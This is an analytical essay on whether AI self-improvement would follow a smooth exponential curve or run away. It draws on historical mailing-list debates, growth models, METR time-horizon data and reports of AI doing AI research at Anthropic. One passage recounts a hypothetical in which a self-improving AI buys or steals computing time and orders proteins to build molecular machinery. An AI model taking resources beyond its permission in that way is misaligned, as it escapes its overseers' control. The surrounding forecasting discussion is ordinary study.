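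If a laboratory built one machine that thought better than any human, but neither people nor the machine could improve its design, there would be no feedback loop. If governments came to rely on the machine's advice without knowing its goals, people would still find it very hard to predict what their governments would do.

Vinge described a similar case in a 1998 message, included in the selected posts by Finney and colleagues. An upload is a digital copy of a human brain, and it would think faster on a faster computer. Vinge wrote that if this were the only kind of superhumanity, uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", and the original blueprint would limit them even if they were immortal. To everyone else, they would still be a form of superhuman intelligence.

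Suppose a machine improves itself as fast as the strong intelligence explosion claim requires, but its only goal remains calculating more digits of pi. People who knew this could predict that a huge amount of matter and energy would go into calculating pi, but not how the machine would obtain them. Each improvement would make the machine more likely to succeed, so the explosion would make this outcome easier to predict.

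But the prediction depends on the machine's goal staying the same while it rewrites itself. If each round of improvement has a 99% chance of preserving the goal, the chance that it survives 25 rounds is 78%, and for 100 rounds it is 37%. An explosion therefore makes the mind more predictable by making it better at reaching its goal, but less predictable by giving the goal more chances to change. Which effect is larger depends on how reliably self-improving minds can keep their goals, and we can't infer that from either strong claim.

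### How speed shortens foresight

Under Sandberg's definition of a prediction horizon, rapid change can make the future unpredictable without any superhuman mind. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who disagreed about almost everything else in the 1998 discussion, came close to agreeing on this. Hanson wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly envision what our descendants might become in another billion years. Vinge's claim was radical because he expected a comparable change within a few years. Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would accept that the world would be unknowable to us in a million or a billion years. If so, he said, they were only insisting that the change happen "at a speed I'm comfortable with".

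Both treated foresight as limited by how much change people can see past, rather than by a number of years. The errors that Farmer and Lafond measured in technology forecasts similarly build up from one shock to the next. If research went ten times faster and the shocks came ten times as often, a two-year forecast would be about as uncertain as a twenty-year forecast is now.

People also need time to act on a forecast. Suppose they can see H years ahead at today's pace of change, change becomes s times faster, and they need L years to respond. The time they have to spare is

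H/s − L.

A city that can foresee the next ten years and needs four years to build a flood barrier has six years to spare. If change becomes twice as fast, the city can foresee only five years ahead and has one year to spare. At two and a half times today's pace it has none, and its forecasts are still accurate but come too late to be of use. This happens even though the city's planners are as good at forecasting as before and nobody in the example is smarter than they are.

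An intelligence explosion would speed up change, so people could foresee fewer years ahead even if they knew the goals of the minds involved. This is a reason to think the explosion and a partial horizon support each other. Exponential progress would have the same effect if it continued long enough. If Kurzweil is right that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, people at the end of the century could hardly expect to foresee as many years ahead as people at its beginning could.

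The loss of foresight would not be the same for everyone. In a 1993 passage that Hanson quotes, Vinge wrote that natural selection tries things out in the real world, while humans can imagine the consequences first and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations even faster would give a further advantage. Whoever has the machines can therefore see further ahead, in terms of change, while their discoveries make the future less predictable for everyone else.

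Hal Finney worried about what this would do to society. He suggested that new ideas might leave the laboratories far faster than society could absorb them, with some people pushing ahead, others hanging back and others trying to hold everything together. Hanson replied that there had always been far more ideas than people could put into practice, and that the speed at which people could absorb changes had long limited growth. If that remained true after the threshold, people might still be able to predict what their cities would look like in five years, long after they had lost the ability to predict what the laboratories would discover next month.

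## Can self-improvement run along a smooth, predictable curve?

Accelerating change and the intelligence explosion both predict fast progress, so any conflict between their strong claims must be over the shape of the curve. One well-known argument for an explosion assumes Moore's law and concludes that progress will depart from it.

### How a steady curve becomes a runaway

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made an early version of the argument in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that the work of computer scientists halves the price of computing every four years. If machines of equal ability doubled the number of computer scientists, the price would halve every two years instead. The same budget would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make prices fall faster still.

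He wrote this as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the research community, with all human computer scientists counted as 1, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. R is the yearly spending on artificial scientists, and A is a constant chosen so that humans alone would double x every four years. With any steady budget, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's budget could buy artificial scientists equivalent to the whole human community at the starting price, this takes about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget, it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21 and a half.

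Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and he instead estimated that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in 11 years. He compared the effect to a century of inventions, from relativity to lasers, arriving in a single year.

Yudkowsky put a similar argument to the Extropians' mailing list in November 1996, with faster researchers in place of more numerous ones. In *Sites*, a message of 18 November 1996, he announced an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes a version of its opening, which runs roughly as follows:

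1. Computing speed doubles every two years.
2. Researchers produce these doublings, so speed doubles every two years of work.
3. Once AIs do the research, they think at the speed of the computers they run on, so speed doubles every two years of *their* time.
4. The first doubling after that takes two years on an ordinary clock, the next takes one year, and the ones after that take six months, three months and so on.

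The whole series adds up to four years. After ten doublings, computers are 1,024 times as fast, and the infinitely many doublings still to come fit into about a day and a half.

The premise is a steady exponential curve in researcher time, and the conclusion is a curve that goes vertical in calendar time. While humans do the research, the two kinds of time pass at the same rate, so it doesn't matter which one Moore's law depends on. Once AIs do the research, the rates differ, and the law's doubling time can stay the same in only one kind of time.

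Yudkowsky later partly distanced himself from the infinity too. In a 2000 letter to the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, he wrote that he and others had "half-seriously speculated" about it.

### The returns to research

The 1996 series assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Robin Hanson had questioned this earlier in the same exchange, pointing out that each gain in smartness might be so much harder than the last that even smarter beings would take longer to make it. Yudkowsky replied that no extra smartness was necessary, only "recursive Moore's Law". Hanson answered that computer power isn't smartness and that the doubling premise needed a more detailed argument.

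A simple model covers both positions. Let r, the returns to research, be the number of times a technology doubles each time the total research put into it doubles. Suppose the researchers run on the technology, so they work twice as fast each time it doubles.

1. To double the technology, the total research ever done has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). With r = 1, it has to double. With r = 0.5, it has to quadruple.
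2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. With r = 1, for example, the total might go from 100 units to 200 and then to 400, so the first doubling takes 100 new units and the next takes 200.
3. The researchers now work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

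The table shows some examples in which the first doubling takes two years.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | First four doublings, in years | Years until the technology is 1,024 times better | Years until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 2, 2.7, 3.6, 4.9 | 107 | never |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.4 | 12.6 | 18.3 |
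| 2 | 0.71 | 2, 1.4, 1, 0.7 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Extremely large | 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4.0 | 4 |

The last row is the 1996 series, where r has to be so large that 2^(1/r) is practically 1 for each doubling to take no more research than the one before. Hanson's worry corresponds to the top row, where smarter researchers take longer over each doubling even though they think faster.

All of these curves are smooth. In continuous form, the model is the equation dX/dt = gX^φ from growth economics, with φ = 2 − 1/r. When r is 1, φ is 1 and growth is exponential. When r is 1.2, φ is about 1.17, and the curve steepens without a jump or a corner until it approaches infinity or, in any real case, a physical limit. The first three doublings take 5.4 years when r is 1.2 and six years when r is 1, a difference far too small to stand out from the usual errors in technology forecasts.

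### More than one further improvement

In 2007, Yudkowsky required each improvement to trigger, on average, more than 1.000 further improvements "of similar magnitude". Suppose each improvement is a doubling, and we count the further doublings that follow within the time the last one took. That count exceeds one exactly when r exceeds 1, so the strong claim roughly means that r stays above 1 all the way to superintelligence.

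But Yudkowsky's wording sets no time limit, and without one the chain in this model never dies out. Even with r = 0.7, another doubling always follows, though each takes 35% longer than the last. He also doesn't say whether "similar magnitude" means equal percentages or equal amounts. If it means equal amounts, the dividing line falls to r = 0.5. A technology with r = 0.7 still gains more each year than the year before, even though its doublings take longer.

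Real nuclear chain reactions can be both smooth and predictable. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes the first one that people made, in a pile of uranium and graphite bricks at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led to 1.0006 further neutrons on average, and their number doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge, shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. The growth was smooth and exponential, and Fermi had calculated beforehand that the pile would become able to sustain a reaction between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks.

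So a runaway feedback loop can follow the kind of curve that accelerating change describes. Fermi's pile had a constant doubling time because each generation of neutrons took as long as the one before. An intelligence explosion with r above 1 grows faster than exponentially because each generation of minds also works faster.

### Dating an explosion

An explosion of this kind contradicts the part of accelerating change's strong claim that says progress is exponential, if that part is meant to cover the period after AIs take over the research. The doubling time would keep shrinking, so progress would not be exponential in calendar time. It could still be smooth. Whether anyone could predict its date would depend on how well they knew three numbers: the date when AIs take over the research, the length of the first doubling after that, and r.

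Small errors in r change the forecast a lot when r is near 1, but very little when r is large. If the first doubling takes two years, a millionfold improvement takes 92 years with r = 0.9, 40 years with r = 1 and 23 years with r = 1.1. It takes 4.7 years with r = 5, and the time approaches four years as r grows further. In every case, the forecaster also has to assume that r stays the same over all twenty doublings.

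If r is large, the explosion is so short that the hard part is predicting when it starts. A message on the Extropians' list, *Nanotechnology*, gives a version of the 1996 argument with an 18-month doubling time. It puts the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of the day at 10¹², a gap of about 17 doublings or 25 years. The runaway takes another three years and ends around 2025. If the brain estimate were 100 times too low, the end would come ten years later, a delay more than three times as long as the runaway. Solomonoff was less confident about the start. He thought that a general theory of problem solving, which he regarded as the main bottleneck, could take from one to 50 years.

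That message used a hardware curve to date the start, as Vinge did, and dropped the calendar version of Moore's law only for the last three of the 28 years.

Fermi could do better because he understood neutrons. As his team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in small steps, the reaction rose and leveled off each time. Fermi predicted that after the last step it would keep climbing, though anyone who had only the graph would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky thinks that nobody understands minds nearly as well, and he gives the date of an intelligence explosion as an example of something we probably can't know.

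### When improvements get harder

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson argued against the idea that r is very large. He imagined an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. If this task stays just as hard as the engineer gets smarter, intelligence reaches infinity at a finite date. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but the value of further schooling still eventually falls. Factory workers get more productive with practice, but at a slowing rate that follows a power law.

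The model gives a power law for any fixed r, so the shape of the workers' curve doesn't rule out an explosion, though its steepness might. If productivity rises by 25% each time experience doubles, r is about 0.32, and in a self-improvement loop each doubling of productivity would take more than four times as long as the last. But factory workers repeat one task, while researchers can switch to a new approach when an old one stops producing gains, so the example doesn't tell us much about r for research.

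Hanson had better evidence from chip design. Computers had been making engineers more productive for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up. He concluded that the engineers' tasks had become harder as their abilities grew. Eugene Leitl, another member of the mailing list, had complained in 1996 that faster computers hardly saved him any time, because bigger programs used up the extra speed.

Yudkowsky took up the question of tools ten years later, when he and Hanson debated the intelligence explosion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes that revealed nothing about how to build them. He thought it would be far wrong to guess that chips would then double in power every 1.8 months, ten times as fast as before.

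This is a good reply to Hanson. The engineers still have to think at human speed, so better tools shorten only part of the work, and we can't tell from decades of better tools what would happen if the engineers themselves sped up. But the same reasoning applies to any part of the work that faster thinking can't shorten. The philosopher Max More, who founded the Extropians' movement, made this objection in his own 1998 comment. He wrote that very fast minds would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and that they would need money and the cooperation of slower people and companies.

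Suppose a doubling takes 24 months, with 21.6 months spent thinking and 2.4 spent waiting for experiments and factories. If the thinking time halves with each doubling and the waiting time stays the same, successive doublings take 24, 13.2, 7.8, 5.1 and 3.8 months, approaching 2.4. The growth rate rises for about four and a half years, and then growth becomes almost exactly exponential again, with doublings about ten times as fast as before. If half of the original 24 months were waiting time, doublings would end up only twice as fast. A forecaster who extended Moore's law past this transition would correctly predict exponential growth but overestimate the doubling time.

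Max More expected something like this, which he called "a Surge, not a Singularity". His view is consistent with the core claim of the intelligence explosion, since he agreed that superintelligent minds would find it easier to create even better ones. But he doubted that they would do so in weeks or hours, and thought it might take years, decades or even centuries.

Waiting time may not stay the same, because minds that are better as well as faster might need fewer experiments or build faster laboratories. In the explosion Yudkowsky imagined in 2013, an AI starts with improvements that need no new factories, such as rewriting its own software and buying or stealing time on other computers. By the time these run out, it is clever enough to design proteins and order them by email from laboratories, some of which promise delivery within 72 hours. It uses the proteins to build molecular machinery,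 and the machinery to build faster processors. Every stage has to succeed for the runaway to continue, and each needs a different skill, so the scenario requires a much stronger assumption than r above 1 for software alone.

More also asked why a human-level AI should be able to raise its own intelligence when human scientists have not managed to raise theirs. Yudkowsky answered in 2013 that engineers can read and edit a program much more easily than a brain, which he compared to a mass of undocumented code running on tiny, noisy filaments. But *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), a reply to More on the mailing list, conceded that an AI could get stuck at the human level. If programmers wrote it so efficiently that it reached that level on a tenth of the expected hardware, it would have no extra computing power to expand into. It might also be unable to write more efficient code than its makers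 had.

### Kurzweil's answers

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil accepted the logic of runaway AI but thought it would take time to begin. He imagined asking a hundred people from a shopping mall to improve human intelligence. They would make little progress, even with the plans of the brain, and thinking faster wouldn't immediately help. A hundred scientists and engineers would have a better chance. Kurzweil thought a machine that passes the Turing test would be more like the shoppers, so he expected a period of consolidation between that milestone in 2029 and the singularity in the mid-2040s.

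Kurzweil was right that a machine needs more than average human ability to improve its own design. Solomonoff also put about ten years between the first machine with roughly human problem-solving ability and a group of 10,000 that would match the whole computer science community. But he pointed out that once the first machine has gone through its expensive training, the next one can copy what it has learned very cheaply. If one machine becomes a good engineer, there can soon be a hundred. The length of Kurzweil's delay therefore depends on how long machines take to get from ordinary competence to expertise, which a curve of computing power doesn't measure. The delay also doesn't change r, so the growth after it could be just as explosive.

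Another of Kurzweil's answers does concern r. Yudkowsky recalls that when they first met, he asked Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer first equals one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same Moore's law trend. He wanted to know why the trend would stay the same once minds with a billion times the computing power were doing the research. Kurzweil replied that Moore's law would keep going because of superintelligence. He seemed to suggest that improving chips would become harder at the same rate as the minds working on them became better at it.

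In the model, this means that r is exactly 1. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns makes the same assumption, in the form φ = 1. The model allows r = 1, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, and a value close to 1 wouldn't be enough. A billionfold improvement takes about 30 doublings, and with r = 1.2 the thirtieth would take less than a twenty-eighth as long as the first. Yudkowsky notes that Kurzweil was answering on the spot and may since have changed his mind.

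Their disagreement is partly about which kind of evidence to trust. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they ask when they finished last year than if they imagine each step. Psychologists call this taking the outside view, and it favors extending the curve, since people have decades of data on chips and none on superintelligence. The Lucas critique supports the other side. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a pattern in past economic data can break down when a government changes its policy, because people's behavior produced the pattern and their behavior changes too. Human engineers produced Moore's law, so replacing them could break that pattern as well.

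Yudkowsky supports the second position with his example of minds that run a million times as fast as ours. It is hard to believe that they would still need 18 months to produce the next generation of chips, unless nearly all of that time went to something other than thinking. This is a strong argument against an unchanged doubling time, but it doesn't show that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

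### What past progress says about r

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper describes three possible outcomes, using k for the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers:

- If k is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Each gain requires exponentially more work, and even millions of artificial geniuses achieve only a little more than one.
- If k is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up until the economy doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the description.
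- If k is well above one and improvements follow quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky found mixed evidence in past progress. Chip makers invested exponentially more money and researcher-hours in each generation of processors, but computing power doubled faster than the investment did, which suggests an r above 1 for chips. He suspected that in many sciences, exponentially more effort produces only a roughly constant amount of progress each year. He concluded that no single law covers all these cases, and that researchers should model how each kind of investment produces its results instead of picking a favorite historical curve.

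Whether progress in computer chess looks like a fizzle or like exponential growth depends on how it is measured. A graph on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) shows the best programs' Elo ratings since the 1980s. The ratings rose in almost a straight line for over thirty years, although computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. Measured this way, progress looks like a fizzle. But under the Elo formula, each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential curve in odds. Neither scale measures how much more research a mind can do after it improves, which is the quantity the model requires.

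Yudkowsky also argued that Moore's law makes a fizzle unlikely. If the difficulty of improving chips rose fast enough to prevent an explosion, he wrote, human engineers should have made less than exponential progress, but they did better than that. This would follow if annual research had stayed constant, because total research would then have grown linearly and, with any fixed r, chips would have improved only as a power of time.

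But by his own account, research on chips grew exponentially. If total research doubled every 17 months, an r of 0.7 would produce the two-year doubling of Moore's law, but so would an r of 1.2 if research doubled every 29 months. In a self-improvement loop, progress would slow down in the first case and keep accelerating in the second. So we can infer almost nothing from the smoothness of the past curve about what happens when the researchers run on the chips. To find r, a forecaster also needs a record of how much research went in.

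### Christiano and Yudkowsky on sudden takeoff

More recently, the debate has moved from whether AI progress will run away to how suddenly. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended what he called a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. This is slow only by the standards of the singularity debate, since at 3% growth a year, world output takes about 23 years to double. Christiano rejected a constant doubling time as firmly as Yudkowsky did, but he expected growth to accelerate gradually.

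His main argument was that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse at it. Companies compete, so they will use the slightly worse one, and it will already have sped up progress by the time the excellent one arrives.

Yudkowsky discussed this with Christiano in a long written exchange that MIRI published in 2021. He thought human evolution was a counterexample. Human brains are larger versions of brains much like those of chimpanzees, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have made no progress toward it. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so that ability could appear suddenly. AI companies aim directly at useful abilities and are less likely to leave an easy, valuable improvement unused. This weakens the analogy, but companies can only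 aim at abilities they know how to produce.

Yudkowsky also expected regulation and other obstacles to stop early AI systems from transforming the economy. If he is right, economic growth could look fairly normal until AI systems became powerful enough to act without anyone's permission. Christiano's four-year doubling would then never happen, even if the technology had improved gradually.

Past cases are hard to classify as smooth or sudden. When the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016, the win looked like a sudden leap to the public. But most of the program's main components, such as tree search and neural networks trained to judge positions, had already appeared in published research, so you can describe AlphaGo as gradual progress in the components or as a jump in the program as a whole.

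Christiano and Yudkowsky also forecast whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave a probability of about 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems with gold-medal scores. The result favors Yudkowsky, but only by a factor of about two, and it's better evidence that progress was fast than that it was sudden.

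For forecasters, the main difference between the two views is how much warning they would get. Suppose AI systems add 1% to human research effort this year and their contribution doubles annually, while each doubling of the technology takes a fixed amount of research. A doubling time that starts at 24 months falls to about 21 months after four years and 10 to 11 months after seven. Someone tracking both research effort and results could notice the change and start to estimate r while humans were still doing most of the work. But if AI systems contribute almost nothing until they gain one missing ability, the doubling time stays at 24 months until then, and forecasters can't measure r until the explosion has begun.

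## Have AI's progress curves changed as AI takes on AI research?

AI systems now do enough AI research for forecasters to start checking whether it affects the pace of progress. If Kurzweil was right that improvements get harder about as fast as the researchers get better, the doubling time should stay the same in calendar time while AI takes over more of the work. If the returns to research are high enough for an intelligence explosion, the doubling time should shrink as AI's share grows, and then keep shrinking.

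A single drop in the doubling time wouldn't show that progress is running away, because progress can speed up once and then continue along a steeper exponential curve when companies hire more people, buy more computers or find a better training method.

### Longer and longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

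1. Skilled people complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while researchers time them.
2. AI models try the same tasks.
3. For each model, the researchers fit a curve that gives its chance of success on a task of any given length, measured in human working time.
4. The model's 50% time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50%.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. Its success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always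 failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger set of tasks for 14 of the original 33 models. Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the doubling time for models released since 2024 was 89 days. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. By itself, a cut of that size at the end of a two-year trend would lengthen the doubling time by only a few days. Later estimates are nonetheless longer than 89 days, including the four months that Anthropic gave in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

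These differences matter a lot to anyone who wants to put dates on future systems:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Time to get from 16-hour tasks to one-month tasks (167 working hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 24 months |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 14 months |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 10 months |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. A forecaster who extended the seven-month doubling trend from there would have expected a 12-hour horizon around March 2027, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly that level in February 2026. The forecast would have been wrong by 13 months over a span of about two years, even though progress was fairly smooth throughout.

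METR also found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola is the shape the curve would have if progress were running away towards a finite date. But the fit used models released up to March 2025, when AI systems still led hardly any research, so it shows the curve's shape before the feedback loop could have had much effect.

METR can't easily extend the test to later models. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the model's result as "at least" 16 hours. We can't tell from a lower bound whether the doubling time is still shrinking, so the best-known curve in the debate became unusable just as AI began to lead a noticeable share of the work.

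Even with longer tasks, a shrinking doubling time would be hard to interpret. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year project without learning many new skills, and the same may be true of AI. In that case the horizon's doubling time would shrink even if research continued at the same pace.

### A bend in 2024

The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The curve has been close to a straight line since then. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year.

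A straight line on this index corresponds to exponential growth in the resources behind it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes an estimate that a model trained with ten times as much compute scores about 15 points higher. It also cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. Together, these trends make training 12 to 15 times as effective every year, which would raise scores by 16 to 18 points a year.

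So the pace since 2024 is about what we should expect from ordinary growth in computing and steady human progress on algorithms. The slower pace before April 2024 is what needs explaining. This estimate is crude because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so some of the progress attributed to compute may come from the algorithms.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the feedback loop caused the bend. Cunningham and colleagues note that even in February 2025, ten months after the bend, estimates of how much AI helped engineers were not conclusively above zero. An influential study from that year found that AI reduced the productivity of experienced programmers.

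A better candidate is a new training method. During 2024, companies began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, to train models to reason at length before they reply. OpenAI released the first well-known model of this kind, o1, in September. That is five months after the bend, but the bend's date is an estimate. The method works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. METR's tasks and many of Epoch's tests are of that kind.

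### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its R&D Automation Index uses Epoch's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

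Anthropic calculated these shares from its own internal records, such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. A company has reasons to care how such a number turns out, since a high one may impress investors and a frightening one may attract regulators. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to bring in outside evaluators with access comparable to its employees'.

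A share of the work is also different from a speed-up. If AI does a fraction p of the work s times as fast, and nothing else changes, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The other 74% did change, because AI helps with most of it, but the example shows how slow steps limit the total. By mid-2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's new code, and the company found that its people had trouble reviewing code as quickly as Claude produced it.

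Employees' own estimates are much higher. Some who answered informal polls at Anthropic in October 2026 thought that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Even if half of the company's work went 12 times as fast, the formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.8 times. The estimates may also be wrong. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

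Anthropic's official estimate was more cautious. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace.

### METR's visit to Anthropic

The best outside evidence appeared on 5 November 2026. METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and had interviewed its staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its main findings:

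- In October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.
- On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
- METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it called this number very uncertain.
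- Researchers mostly used AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions were still minor, but there were signs that they would soon matter more.

This could be consistent with Anthropic's August estimate that AI had not doubled its pace, because the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its own past, while Anthropic compared its progress with what it would have been without AI. If progress was twice as fast as before and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone made it about 1.8 times as fast.

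If METR is right, the doubling time at one leading company has roughly halved, mostly because AI took on more of the research. That is evidence for the core claim of the intelligence explosion, that a feedback loop exists, and against the version of accelerating change in which today's doubling time stays the same after AI researchers arrive. METR found that the effect came well before full automation, and had earlier accused Anthropic of overlooking that possibility.

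But outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material, and METR wrote that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI was speeding up the research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

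METR gave two reasons why its figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on other tasks may be slower. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The second reason fits the calculation above from compute and algorithms, at least for the period before the 2024 bend.

The public record also shows no doubling yet. If the whole industry had doubled its pace in October 2025, the best score on the Epoch index should have risen by about 30 points a year since then, but up to September 2026 it rose at about half that rate. One reason may be that METR saw unreleased models. Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and METR says its own figure was higher because it included newer models. Or Anthropic may have sped up more than its competitors. Scores for models the leading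 companies release over the next year should show which explanation is closer to the truth.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep getting faster even if human labor, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. This is close to Yudkowsky's strong claim, except that the acceleration may last for only part of the way to superintelligence. They wrote their paper before METR's visit to Anthropic, but the lead author works at METR, so it isn't a fully independent check on METR's report.

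In their model, progress sustains itself if

r × a × b > 1.

Here r is the returns to research from the previous section's growth model, with algorithmic efficiency as the technology that doubles. The second factor, a, is the proportional increase in research effort when a model scores one point higher on the Epoch index. The third, b, is the number of points models gain on that index when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

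The earlier model simply assumed that researchers get twice as fast each time the technology doubles, which makes a × b equal to 1. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure it:

1. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and research effort also triples, r is about 1.
2. The relation between training compute and index scores suggests that b is about 6.5.
3. The threshold for a is therefore 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point.
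4. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's employees said in a survey that Claude had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point.

With these numbers, r × a × b is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration by themselves, but seem to be getting stronger. The true product may have been lower, because they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate and because people are only one of the inputs to research. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did.

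Their value of r depends on disputed growth rates. The table repeats the third step with other estimates of algorithmic progress they cite, and keeps the assumption that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research (r) | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (first stage of training, largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (first stage of training) | 1.0 | 15% |
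| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages) | 2.1 | 7% |

In the last row the threshold falls below 9%, so the same survey answer would imply a self-sustaining acceleration. If research effort only doubled each year, the low end of estimates for staff growth, r could be as high as 3.3. But if employees became only twice as productive, the high end of a METR survey of technical workers, a would be about 4% and the acceleration would not be self-sustaining even with r at 2.1. The available data therefore don't show whether r × a × b is above or below one.

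Studies of earlier progress don't settle the question either. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho in 2024, and Eth and Davidson of the research group Forethought in 2025, estimated the returns to software research. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work as finding that better software doesn't ease further improvement enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. Sustained acceleration would also require AI systems that do research, which past software projects didn't have.

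In a METR (2026) note, two of the paper's authors called their numbers a very loose first draft. They regard *a* as the most uncertain link and wrote that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### A doubled pace without a runaway

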